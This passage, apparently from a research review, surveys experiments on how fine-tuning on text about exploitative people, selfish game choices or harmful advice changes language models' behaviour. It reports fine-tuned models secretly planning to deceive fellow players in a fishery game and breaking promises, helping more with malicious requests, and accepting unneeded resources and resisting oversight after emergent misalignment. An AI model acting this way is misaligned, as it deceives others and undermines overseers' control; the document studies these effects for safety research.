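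The models' forecasts don't explain how much they sent. The original model predicted that a stranger would return $11.30 if it sent the full $10, a small profit, but it sent very little. The antisocial models predicted a return of $9.73, a small loss, but sent more than twice as much as the original. Kumar and colleagues asked for the forecast and the choice in separate conversations, so the models produced each without seeing the other.

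Clearer differences appeared when the models saw a record of ten past exchanges. In some trials, the other player had returned plenty of money, and in others almost none. Kumar and colleagues also ran trials in which a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest. The table shows the average amount sent.

| Who decides the return | Original model | Prosocial models | Antisocial models |
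|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a good record | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user with a good record | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device with a good record | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person with a bad record | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device with a bad record | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial models sent $0.08 to a person with a bad record and $7.19 to a device with the same record, while the original model hardly distinguished between the two. The antisocial models had become unwilling to give money to a person who had treated others badly. Greed can't explain the difference, because the record shows that little comes back, and a player who cared only about money would send nothing to either. The models also hadn't become reluctant to part with money in general, since they sent the device more than the prosocial models did.

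The third row is also evidence against a general loss of generosity. When the device had a good record, the prosocial and antisocial models sent it almost the same amount. The antisocial models sent AI-assistant users, the group in the articles, about half as much as they sent other people with an equally good record. The label's match with the training text could explain this gap, but not the refusal to send money to a person with a bad record, which appeared without that label.

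Some of the responses to records are hard to explain. After seeing three bad exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial models both sent nothing. After seeing ten, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial models sent $4.3, despite the additional evidence of cheating. The prompt's length or layout may have affected how much they sent.

In the dictator game, the original model gave a stranger nothing. The antisocial models gave a stranger $3.02 on average, but the three copies varied widely. The antisocial models gave an AI-assistant user $0.87 on average, and the reported spread implies that one copy gave about $2.60 and the other two almost nothing. The prosocial models gave AI-assistant users more on average than the antisocial models did. This difference suggests that the articles affected giving even when the recipient could not give anything back. However, training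 on articles about exploitative people did not make the model give less than the original.

Olmo's results were closer to what one might expect. Its prosocial models sent a stranger $3.4, the original model sent $2.3 and the antisocial models sent $1.1. However, the prosocial models predicted they would get slightly less money back than the antisocial ones did ($12.6 against $13.2). When the recipient had a bad record, Olmo's antisocial models again sent more to a device than to a person ($3.5 against $1.5), but the gap was smaller than in Qwen. Olmo's prosocial models sent the device with a bad record $6.5, more than its antisocial models did, whereas in Qwen the antisocial models sent more.

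### The fishery

In the fishery game, five players share a lake, which stays full if each takes 10 tons per month. Kumar and colleagues told every player to maximise its own long-term income. Some of the fine-tuned models answered with pieces of articles instead of a catch, so before the game the researchers gave every model, including the original, 100 short training steps on using software tools. This reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

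| Group of five | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months | Average catch per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 113 tons |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 82 tons |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 20 tons |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 109 tons |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 34 tons |

The single antisocial player took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each of the others took 10. In all 15 runs, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the other players. In later months, it took more than it had promised on 32 of the 39 occasions when Kumar and colleagues could compare the two.

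In one run, the antisocial player, named Luke in the game, took 25 tons in the first month. When the others objected, Luke proposed a limit of 15 tons each and they agreed, although the lake would hold only 70 tons and could sustain a catch of 7 each. The next month, Luke took 24 tons and the others took 46 between them, which emptied the lake. Luke blamed a miscalculation, but it had written in its private notes that it would exceed the limit while appearing to comply.

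Luke's deceit was only one cause of the collapse. Even if Luke had taken nothing in the second month, the others' 46 tons would have left only 24 in the lake, which would have grown back to 48. The original models had kept the lake full as long as everyone took 10 tons, but once someone broke that pattern, they agreed to a limit too high to sustain the lake. A group that was better at arithmetic, or that could exclude a member, might have survived an antisocial player.

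The antisocial models also did badly for themselves. In groups made up only of antisocial models, they caught 20 tons each, while original models caught 113 by cooperating. Even a lone antisocial player probably caught only about 60 tons, judging from the reported inequality between players. A selfish player who understood how the lake worked would have limited its catch, at least until the last month. These models seem to have learned to get ahead of other players more than to increase their own income.

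Luke's notes suggest how descriptions of other people could have shaped the model's own behavior. Before the second catch, the model wrote that seeking an unfair edge was "the central regularity of this environment". Gemma's articles had used the phrase "central regularity" for the motives of AI users. The model apparently extended the claim from those users to a group of fishermen, then acted as one of them. Since the game gives it a human name and trade, it may simply have done what it predicted such a person would do.

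That reading fits Andreas's account of models as simulators of writers, except that the selfishness comes from the text's descriptions of people rather than from its writers. Researchers could test this reading by telling the model that it is an AI assistant managing a boat among human crews. If it then kept its promises, that would suggest its earlier deceit was part of a role it was playing.

A role in one game can't be the whole explanation, however. On TRAIT, the personality test that Xing and colleagues used on their Twitter-trained models, the share of psychopathic answers rose from 2 percent in the original model to 96 percent in the antisocial models. Narcissistic answers rose from 12 to 86 percent and Machiavellian ones from 22 to 96 percent. The test was not about fishing, though many of its questions, like the articles, concern using other people.

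The prosocial groups' failures make the fishery results harder to interpret. Only 6 of 15 prosocial groups lasted the year, compared with all five original groups, though training on articles about kindness should not have made the models worse at sharing a lake. The fine-tuning probably damaged some of the skills that the game needs. Kumar and colleagues report no fishery runs for models trained on the task-only articles or ordinary web text, which would have shown how much damage to expect from neutral training. The fairest comparison is therefore between the prosocial and antisocial models, which had the same amount of training. The prosocial groups lasted much longer, at 9.3 months on average against 1.1.

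Only part of the pattern held on Olmo. No group with one antisocial player reached month 12, but only 7 of 15 groups with one prosocial player did. All 15 groups made up of only prosocial models also collapsed early, and the original model sustained the lake in three of five runs. Olmo did not get the extra training in using tools, which may explain some of the difference.

### Ordinary self-interest

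In the self-advancing articles, people pursue their own goals by legitimate means and respect other people's rights. These articles resemble ordinary selfish writing more closely than the antisocial ones do, because few people who write competitively online are planning fraud. Most probably want a promotion, a better price or a win in an argument.

Kumar and colleagues tested all four kinds of model on requests that a user might make for harmless, ambiguous or malicious reasons. The antisocial models attributed bad intentions to the user in 78 percent of the harmless requests. The self-advancing, prosocial, task-only and original models did so in at most 2 percent. When the prompt included five earlier requests with exploitative purposes instead of prosocial ones, the rate at which models attributed bad intentions to ambiguous requests rose by 26 percentage points for the self-advancing models,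 29 for the prosocial models and 28 for the task-only models. The antisocial models' rate did not change, but it could hardly have risen, since it was already 99 percent.

The models also wrote short descriptions of the people asking them for advice. Words about manipulation, deception or coercion appeared in 36 percent of the antisocial models' descriptions and in no more than 8 percent of any other model's. On these measures, text about people getting ahead honestly had about the same effect as text about people finishing their work.

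The models' responses to malicious requests show why the difference between self-interest and exploitation matters. Kumar and colleagues scored help from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full assistance. The antisocial models helped slightly less than the original with harmless requests (0.79 against 0.87), as a suspicious assistant might. But they helped far more with malicious requests (0.27 against 0.03), which caution would have led them to refuse. The antisocial models had apparently learned both that users are exploitative and that exploitation is normal. The self-advancing articles never approve of cheating, so models could learn only a milder lesson from them.

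It is too early to call ordinary self-interest in training text harmless. Kumar and colleagues left the self-advancing models out of their main trust-game comparison and out of the fishery, the two tests in which the antisocial models stood out most. The articles may also have repeated what the models had already learned about people, in which case training on them would change the models' behaviour little. When Kumar and colleagues asked five leading models why people use AI, all five gave the largest share to legitimate self-advancement.

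That existing view may come from post-training. After pretraining and a little conversation training so that it could answer, Olmo gave the largest share to people who simply wanted to complete a task. The finished assistant gave the largest share to people advancing themselves. If post-training caused this difference, it can change what a model expects of people as well as how the model behaves.

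### How much text it takes

Developers would not train a model only on articles about exploitative users, so Kumar and colleagues mixed these antisocial articles with ordinary web text. The articles made up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 percent of the mixture, and the total amount of training stayed the same. The 0.1 percent mixture contained only 14 or 15 different antisocial articles, the 1 percent mixture about 130, and the 10 percent mixture about 1,300.

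With web text alone, the models endorsed the antisocial claim in 13.3 percent of their answers. The figure was 64.4 percent at a dose of 1 percent and 97.8 percent at a dose of 100 percent. So about 130 articles, each used around three times in training, were enough to change a model's usual answers about people. Endorsement was generally stronger at higher doses, though the three copies trained at 10 percent differed more from one another.

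The amount of money the models sent to a stranger changed less than their stated beliefs. It fell from $4.38 at a dose of 1 percent to $3.51 at 100 percent, a drop of $0.87, which is not much more than the typical variation between copies. Kumar and colleagues did not run the fishery at the lower doses, so nobody knows whether 130 articles would produce a model that empties the lake.

A dose of 1 percent in fine-tuning is also not equivalent to 1 percent of a pretraining corpus. Each run used about 43 million tokens, so a 1 percent dose contained roughly 430,000 tokens of antisocial text, less than a ten-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. A web archive would also have included a great many accounts of people behaving decently, which would have counteracted the articles' effect.

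### Gloomy stories and misbehaving machines

The antisocial articles are unpleasant as well as accusatory, so their tone alone might have changed the models. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had Gemma write pairs of emotional stories about good and bad luck in which no one was to blame. For example, a mild spring fills an orchard with fruit in one story, and frost and rain destroy the blossom in the other. They trained one copy of Qwen on the fortunate stories and another on the unfortunate ones.

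Neither copy came to treat people as exploitative. Words about manipulation appeared in 4 percent of their descriptions of users, compared with 36 percent for the antisocial models, and neither copy attributed bad intentions to users who made harmless requests. So a gloomy tone doesn't produce the antisocial models' suspicion.

The evidence is less clear for money. In a separate set of trust-game prompts, the original model sent $3.5, the antisocial models $4.1 and the prosocial models $5.5. The copy trained on fortunate stories sent $3.4, and the copy trained on unfortunate ones sent $2.5. Tone alone produced a gap of $0.9, nearly two-thirds of the $1.4 gap between the prosocial and antisocial models. The stories are probably much more emotional than policy briefs and newspaper articles, so the tone of the main corpora should matter less than this suggests. Some of the $0.9 may also be chance,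 because there was only one copy per set of stories.

The copy of Qwen trained on fortunate stories sent almost the same amount of money as the original, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why even the antisocial models sent more. Something in the articles about AI users seems to have raised the amounts, whichever motive they described, but the experiment doesn't show what.

The antisocial articles might also have taught the models that AI assistants are willing accomplices. Kumar and colleagues tested this with two more corpora. The first was the antisocial articles as rewritten by Gemma, which was told to leave out how assistants behave and removed most but not all of that material. The second was a sample of stories and discussions about misbehaving AI from *Alignment Pretraining*. For each kind of model, the fishery row shows how many groups lasted the year when one player was that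 model and the rest were the original model.

| | Original model | Antisocial articles | Antisocial, little on AI conduct | Text about misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the claim that users mostly exploit others | 7% | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| Trust in people, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Sent to a stranger in the trust game | $1.54 | $3.47 | $5.14 | $2.90 |
| Given to a stranger in the dictator game | $0.00 | $3.02 | $9.39 | $6.22 |
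| Psychopathic answers | 2% | 96% | 90% | 5% |
| Fishery groups that reached month 12 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The rewritten articles produced the same distrust, nearly the same personality scores and the same collapse in the fishery, so most of the effect didn't depend on descriptions of assistants. But models trained on the rewritten articles gave a stranger $9.39 out of $10 in the dictator game. They were not selfish in any ordinary sense, even though they distrusted everyone and answered like psychopaths. Their score on any one of these tests would be a poor guide to how they behave in the others.

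The text about misbehaving AI barely changed the models' beliefs about people or their answers to open-ended questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes. This makes it a weak control, because a strong one would have produced a model that behaved as badly as the antisocial models but had a normal view of people.

It did affect the fishery, where all 15 groups made up entirely of these models ran out of fish, after an average of 1.5 months. None of the 102 private notes they wrote in the mixed groups contained a plan to mislead, and in 101 of them the model described its own catch as cooperative or fair. An empty lake alone is therefore poor evidence of selfishness, because a group can also overfish while meaning to share. The antisocial models' plans to deceive and broken promises are better evidence of it than how long their lakes lasted.

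Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the antisocial models had simply lost the Assistant character that Marks and colleagues describe. These models had moved farther than the others along the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. But when Kumar and colleagues limited this movement while the models played, the gap in money sent between prosocial and antisocial models grew from $1.77 to $2.26 instead of closing. The training may have changed the character in a way that this one direction doesn't capture, or it may have left the character the same but changed what it expects of people.

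### Testing authorship

A single model, Gemma, wrote all four main corpora, mostly in the voice of reporters, researchers and policy analysts. It was instructed not to reproduce the misleading memo or email that an exploitative user would have written. The models were therefore trained on many descriptions of exploitative people but almost no text in the voice of someone exploiting others. The results can't show what happens when selfish people write the training text themselves, especially if they write about subjects other than exploitation.

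Models can pick up an author's traits from text that never mentions them, at least when the author is another model. *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models trained on another model's output acquired tendencies ranging from a fondness for owls to violence, although that output contained no reference to violence. Human writing might not carry such hidden signals, but the finding is a good reason to test the effect of authorship separately from that of subject matter.

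An inexpensive pilot study could use text written by models instead of people. Researchers could ask Kumar and colleagues' prosocial and antisocial models to write about kettles, card games and train timetables, delete anything that mentions motives, and train fresh copies of Qwen and Olmo on the results. If only the copies of Qwen changed, the signal would probably be specific to the model family that wrote the text. If Olmo changed too, the writing would contain the trait in a form that other models could learn.

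The full test needs human writers. Researchers could have several hundred volunteers play dictator and public goods games for real money, then give those who kept the most and those who gave the most the same three writing tasks:

| Writing task | Example | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | How to descale a kettle | Whether authorship matters when the subject has nothing to do with motives |
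| Advice on a conflict of interest | How to answer a tenant who asks about a failing boiler | Whether selfish writers' opinions and reasoning have an effect |
| A portrait of someone else | A profile of a greedy neighbour, or of a generous one | Whether the writer or the person described has more influence |

Giving both groups the same writing tasks keeps them on the same subjects. The researchers would still have to match the groups' texts for length, spelling and tone, since a model might otherwise respond to signs of bad temper or poor education. In the portraits, half of each group would describe a greedy person and half a generous one. If a model became stingier after training on generous writers' portraits of greedy people, but not after training on stingy writers' portraits of generous people, the description would matter more than the author.

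Collecting enough text would be the expensive part. A corpus of 11 million words would require 2,200 people per group to write 5,000 words each. The antisocial articles changed stated beliefs when they made up 1 percent of the training text, or about 115,000 words, which 100 writers could produce. But a model would probably need far more text to learn a trait that shows only faintly in someone's instructions for a kettle than to learn a claim that every article states outright. Volunteers could also contribute their old posts, but these would be less closely matched than the set tasks.

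Computing would cost much less. Each of Kumar and colleagues' training runs took 22 to 30 hours on one graphics card. The main experiment would need 24 runs, or about four weeks on a single card, if three copies of the model were trained on each corpus and each of the two groups of writers provided four corpora, counting the two kinds of portrait separately.

A further control would show how large a gap in giving arises when two groups of writers differ in selfishness only by chance. Researchers would pool all the writers, split them at random into two groups, train a model on each group's writing, and measure the gap in giving between the two models. They would repeat this perhaps ten times.

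The test should start with base models, since post-training may mask what a model has learned about people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large comparison in which base models predicted people's answers in experiments better than their post-trained versions did, as Shapira and colleagues also found. Researchers would measure the base models, then give every copy the same post-training and measure it again.

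The first test should be the dictator game, worded in several ways and with no character assigned to the model. A trust game, with a person in one version and a random device in another, would then show whether any change in giving came with a change in trust.

If models absorb their authors' tendencies, copies trained on stingy people's kettle instructions should give less than copies trained on generous people's, and the gap should be larger than the random splits produce. If post-training determines how much models give, the gap should appear in the base models but not in the assistants. If only wording matters, the gap should appear under some descriptions of the game and not others. If stingy writers' advice lowers giving but their kettle instructions don't, models are probably learning from what selfish people recommend rather than absorbing their tendencies.

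## Does training on selfish choices or harmful advice spread to other situations?

A model fine-tuned on examples of players keeping all of a $10 stake will probably keep the money the next time it plays that game. It may have learned a narrow habit, such as keeping the money whenever a prompt asks it to split some, or a general tendency to put itself first, which would also affect how it set prices or advised a landlord about a failing boiler. Both explanations fit the examples equally well, so only tests on other tasks can show which is right.

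Piche and colleagues made models greedy by rewarding them for their own winnings, but tested them only on the games used in training. Other researchers have trained models on one kind of selfish or harmful example and then tested them on tasks that look quite different.

### Four hundred selfish choices

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on demonstration text from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy in this game has three parts: whether to cooperate when moving first, when replying to cooperation, and when replying to defection.

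A purely self-interested player picks the strategy with the highest value of

U_self(x, ŷ) = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ),

where ŷ is what the player expects the partner to do, ζ runs over the ways the game can go, η is the probability of each, and π is the player's own payoff. The moral player maximises

U_moral(x, ŷ) = (1 − κ) · Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ) + κ · Σ η(x, x, ζ) · π(ζ).

The second sum replaces the expected partner with a copy of the player. It measures how well the player would do if everyone acted as the player does, an idea taken from Kant. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which gives the two sums equal weight.

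In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The players' expectations come from an experiment with people, who on average expected a partner to cooperate 33 percent of the time when the partner moved first, 28 percent of the time in reply to cooperation and 11 percent of the time in reply to defection. A self-interested second mover always defects, even if the first mover cooperated, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. Moving first, the same player expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates, but only because doing so earns more points on average.

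With the same payoffs, that strategy is worth 56.6 under the moral formula. The moral player instead opens with cooperation and returns it, because doing so has the highest value of any strategy, 65.3.

Lu and colleagues worked out 400 such choices for each kind of player, wrote out the reasoning behind each one, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then tested the copies on this game, as well as a trust game and an ultimatum game, all simplified to two options per move.

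| Choice | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after partner cooperates | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Sends money in trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Returns money in trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The self-interested copy stopped returning cooperation altogether. It also returned money less often in the trust game, which was not in its training examples, so the training had some effect beyond those examples. But the copy still returned money 55 percent of the time, while a player who cared only about money would never return any. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with 10.

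The self-interested copy always cooperated when moving first, even though its stated expectations of its partner made defection more profitable. Lu and colleagues suggest that this came from the training set, which contained many games where cooperating first earned the most. The copy seems to have learned to give the common answer rather than calculate the best one.

Lu and colleagues also tried describing a self-interested player in the prompt, without any training. GPT-4o remained highly cooperative, so the short description did not have the effect that training on four hundred worked examples had.

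### Prices and driverless cars

To test the copies on a task less like their training, Lu and colleagues had pairs of identical models sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. Sellers who compete fully would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. The researchers used one prompt to stress long-run profit and another to point out that undercutting a rival increases sales.

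| Average price near the end | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested copies | Moral copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stressing long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Prompt stressing undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The self-interested copies charged customers less than untrained GPT-4o did, and they did not earn more by doing so. Under the experiment's demand formula, two sellers charging 1.84 earn about 33 each per round, while two charging 1.73 earn about 31 each. The differences may not be precise, since each pair and prompt had only three runs, but there is no sign that training on selfish choices made the model greedier in business.

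The moral dilemmas involved a driverless car that must kill either its passengers or a larger group of pedestrians. All the models answered every time that it was right to sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians. They differed when asked how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a car that saves the most lives. The self-interested copy averaged 88 when the scenario had it riding with a coworker and 20 when it was riding with a family member. For the same two scenarios, the moral copy averaged 67 and 66, and the original model averaged 71 and 66.

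Lu and colleagues interpret the drop from 88 to 20 as a self-interested response to personal stakes. But when a family member was aboard, the self-interested copy rated a car that always protects its passengers at 0, lower than either of the other models did. A buyer looking after their own family would want that car. The training changed the copy's answers in an unrelated task, but they did not match those of a consistently selfish person.

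### Games that teach pessimism

Selfish play can also spread because a model comes to expect it from others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four different models play a sequence of games. The first three were a three-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, a three-round prisoner's dilemma with four players, and a three-round public goods game. Under standard theory, players should defect throughout games this short. The last was a ten-round public goods game in which cooperation had a better chance because players could pay to punish one another.

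After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next game. Playing the whole sequence of games cut the average payoff in the last one by 27.4 percent, from 211.7 tokens for groups that played only that game to 153.6 tokens.

Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to what they call learned pessimism. In their account, the models came to expect betrayal in the short games and still expected it in a longer game where cooperation could have worked. One DeepSeek model cited the lessons from the four-player prisoner's dilemma as its reason to defect from the first round. The researchers found this kind of pessimism in 62 percent of the reasoning they classified.

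They then repeated the sequence but replaced the strategic lessons with bland advice, such as a reminder to consider the options carefully. Pessimism appeared in under 5 percent of the reasoning, and average earnings rose to 251.1 tokens, more than in the groups that had played no earlier games. So the harm came from the written lessons rather than from playing games that reward defection.

This is weak evidence about training, because the lessons were in the prompt and did not change any model's weights. Lower payoffs also don't necessarily mean less cooperation. When Madmoun and Lahlou let players in the punishment game send each other a one-word message, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent while average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They also acknowledge that the models might have learned a better lesson if the sequence had started with games that favour cooperation.

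Two studies that retrained models suggest that cooperative behavior learned in training can spread to other situations. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* rewarded models for moral choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training could undo a selfish strategy that a model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. In *Pedagogical Games*, training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive settings. Only repeated public goods games had this effect.

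### From bad advice to self-interest

Training on bad advice and faulty code has produced more dramatic spread than training on games. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humanity. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as serving an educational purpose, which suggests that the model responded to the apparent motive as well as the code.

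Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether training on harmful medical advice makes models more self-interested. The training set had 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. Kaplan varied how many questions came with the harmful answer, while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't.

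Kaplan measured self-interest with 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would accept resources, access or independence that its task didn't require. An answer counted as good only if the model declined. The table shows the change in the share of good answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning first | Qwen, answering directly | Llama |
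|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The drop of 4.7 points when 25 percent of the training answers were harmful could be chance, but from 50 percent on, Qwen's direct answers clearly became more self-interested. When the model reasoned first, its answers didn't shift until 90 percent of the training answers were harmful. In a separate run at 75 percent, the drop was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after only 256 tokens of it. Li and Shirado's reasoning models, by contrast, mostly became less cooperative in one-off games. Reasoning may lead a model to draw on its safety training when a question is about gaining power, and on game theory when a question is about payoffs.

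Training only on correct medical advice had little effect on self-interest. When Qwen reasoned before answering, its share of good answers rose from 95.6 to 96.6 percent. Llama's score fell by about 2 points, well within the noise. But the training also lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points when it answered directly.

Kaplan repeated the test with risky financial advice. Training on this advice lowered the share of good answers by 41 points in Llama and by 6 points in Qwen with reasoning, compared with training on prudent advice for the same questions. The Llama result is strong evidence that the effect isn't limited to medicine. The Qwen result disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies based on a misreading of the question. Another weakness is that the risky and prudent answers differed in author as well as in advice. Nobody had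 released a matching prudent set, so Kaplan had a different model write one and matched the two sets for length and tone.

The effects spread to only some kinds of misbehaviour. An earlier run tested seven kinds, and the overall score didn't change. The clearest changes were in self-interest and willingness to accept human oversight, so Kaplan wrote new questions about those two and used them in the main experiments. A general increase in misbehaviour should have shown up in more of the seven.

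The self-interest Kaplan measured also differs from selfishness in an economic game, because a model that says it would keep extra computing power takes nothing from another player. Kumar and colleagues found that a model can do badly on one such measure and well on another.

### Mistakes that people wrote

Language models wrote nearly all the harmful advice in these experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, tested whether text written by people has the same effect. The researchers first had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and personal finance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one of these fields made it broadly malicious. For example, when a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ways to make money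 quickly, it suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on three sets of flawed human writing. The first contained functions with security holes from public software, and the second contained wrong solutions to maths problems. The third contained questions and answers on many subjects, selected because they were faulty in some way, such as referring to a missing graph, or because they violated OpenAI's content rules. For comparison, the researchers used sound human code, good maths answers and ordinary questions and answers.

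In experiments by Wang and colleagues, some models gave malicious answers after only five to ten training steps on human text, but they also became incoherent. Among models that gave incoherent answers less than 5 percent of the time and also passed a looser test of coherence, misalignment was below 1 percent for every human dataset. Flawed human text was only slightly more damaging than sound human text, and not consistently so. The researchers conclude that this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment. They suspect that training a finished model on writing unlike its own disrupts it. Consistent with this, having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human answers reduced both the incoherence and the malice.

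The results differed for a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave malicious answers in 7 percent of cases before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on harmless human text raised that rate as much as threefold while the model stayed coherent. The malicious answers were mostly of the kinds it had given before, so the human text had amplified an existing fault without spreading it to new subjects.

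These results don't show that selfish human writing is safe. A wrong maths solution is usually an honest mistake, and most programmers who leave a security hole do so by accident. Wang and colleagues' synthetic advice, however, came from a model that they had asked to be wrong. The human and synthetic text therefore differed in intention as well as in author, and Betley's educational code suggests that intention matters. Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human text might still cause true emergent misalignment.

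A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), came closer to such a test. It identified web documents linked to the internal features that drive emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents, even after reformatting, either left the models well behaved or made them incoherent, much as random documents did. But fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model generated from the documents did produce misalignment. The documents' content accounted for most of this effect, and the format and the model's phrasing accounted for the rest. So harmful material in people's writing can have little effect on a model until another model rewords it.

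### A character or a resemblance

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to a character that the model learned in pretraining. Suppose a model could answer medical questions as a careful adviser, who gives harmful advice 5 percent of the time, or as a malicious one, who gives it 90 percent of the time. The malicious adviser is 18 times as likely to produce each harmful example. If the model initially gives that adviser a weight of 1 percent, two harmful examples raise the weight to about 77 percent. Fine-tuning changes the model more gradually than this calculation does, but in the same direction, because playing the malicious adviser improves the model's predictions. In that role, the model also gives malicious answers about money and politics.

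Their evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Zhang and colleagues used to study generosity. Among 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they found one that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary web text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. If a model stores such characters from its pretraining text, selfish writers could matter even when they have no visible direct effect, because later training might lead the model to act like them.

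Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no general change of character takes place. They think that bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training examples. To measure resemblance, they ran the original model on the training examples and on 822 ordinary user requests that could have a harmful answer. They recorded the model's internal activity h for each request and computed its distance from the average activity m for the training examples:

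distance = 1 − cos(h, m),

where the cosine is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were. In 12 combinations of models and training sets, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that every step further from the training examples brought a milder answer. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

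This correlation overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of up to 20 requests at a time, which smooths out chance differences, and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. But the correlation had the same direction in all 12 cases. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B. After training on wrong career advice, the model gave bad answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training, and less often to questions about everyday relationships or its view of the world.

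The format of the training examples matters as well as their subject. Training on bad medical advice caused much less misbehaviour when Li and colleagues rewrote the advice as computer code with the same content. Across the models and datasets they tried, changing the format reduced the rate of misbehaviour by 52.5 percent on average. This could help explain why training on Lu and colleagues' numerical games, which look nothing like ordinary requests for advice, changed GPT-4o's play in other games more than its character.

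To test the idea of a learned persona directly, Li and colleagues prompted models that had not been fine-tuned to be evil. Their answers were more evil on average than those of the fine-tuned models, but distance from the training examples no longer predicted which answers were worst. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a learned persona. It is good evidence against one that is always active, but a fine-tuned model might still have learned a persona that it adopts mainly when a request resembles its training. Both explanations would then be partly right. Wang and colleagues' own results don't fit a single fixed evil persona either, since models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended crimes less often than models trained on obviously wrong advice.

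### Advice from a forum

Forum posts differ from the training sets in these experiments, so predicting their effects directly from these results is risky. The evidence on human writing suggests that the effects of training on selfish posts would spread less than those of training on synthetic bad advice. The Twitter posts that Xing and colleagues used did raise scores for dark traits, but nobody had chosen those posts for selfishness. The effects of selfish posts might spread more if developers have a model rewrite forum threads as neat questions and answers, as Ettinger and colleagues did with parts of Reddit, and the selfish advice survives the rewriting.

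The similarity explanation implies that training on different forums would affect different behaviour. A landlord who asks a forum how to answer a tenant's question about the boiler writes much as people write to an assistant. Selfish replies to such posts should therefore affect a model's advice on similar conflicts first, and its play in a numerical dictator game much less. Testing a model with an economic game could then miss most of the effect, and a model that scored well might still give selfish advice.

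Selfish advice also differs from bad advice in whom it harms. The medical answers in Kaplan's experiment would harm the person who asked, whereas a forum member who tells a landlord to keep quiet about a faulty boiler is trying to help the landlord and harms the tenant. A model trained on many such replies might learn to help its user with no regard for anyone else, without becoming selfish on its own behalf. Researchers could test this by adapting Kaplan's design to questions from landlords, car sellers and divorcing couples, with a fair and a self-serving answer to each. They would then compare the model's advice in new conflicts with how it splits money between itself and others.

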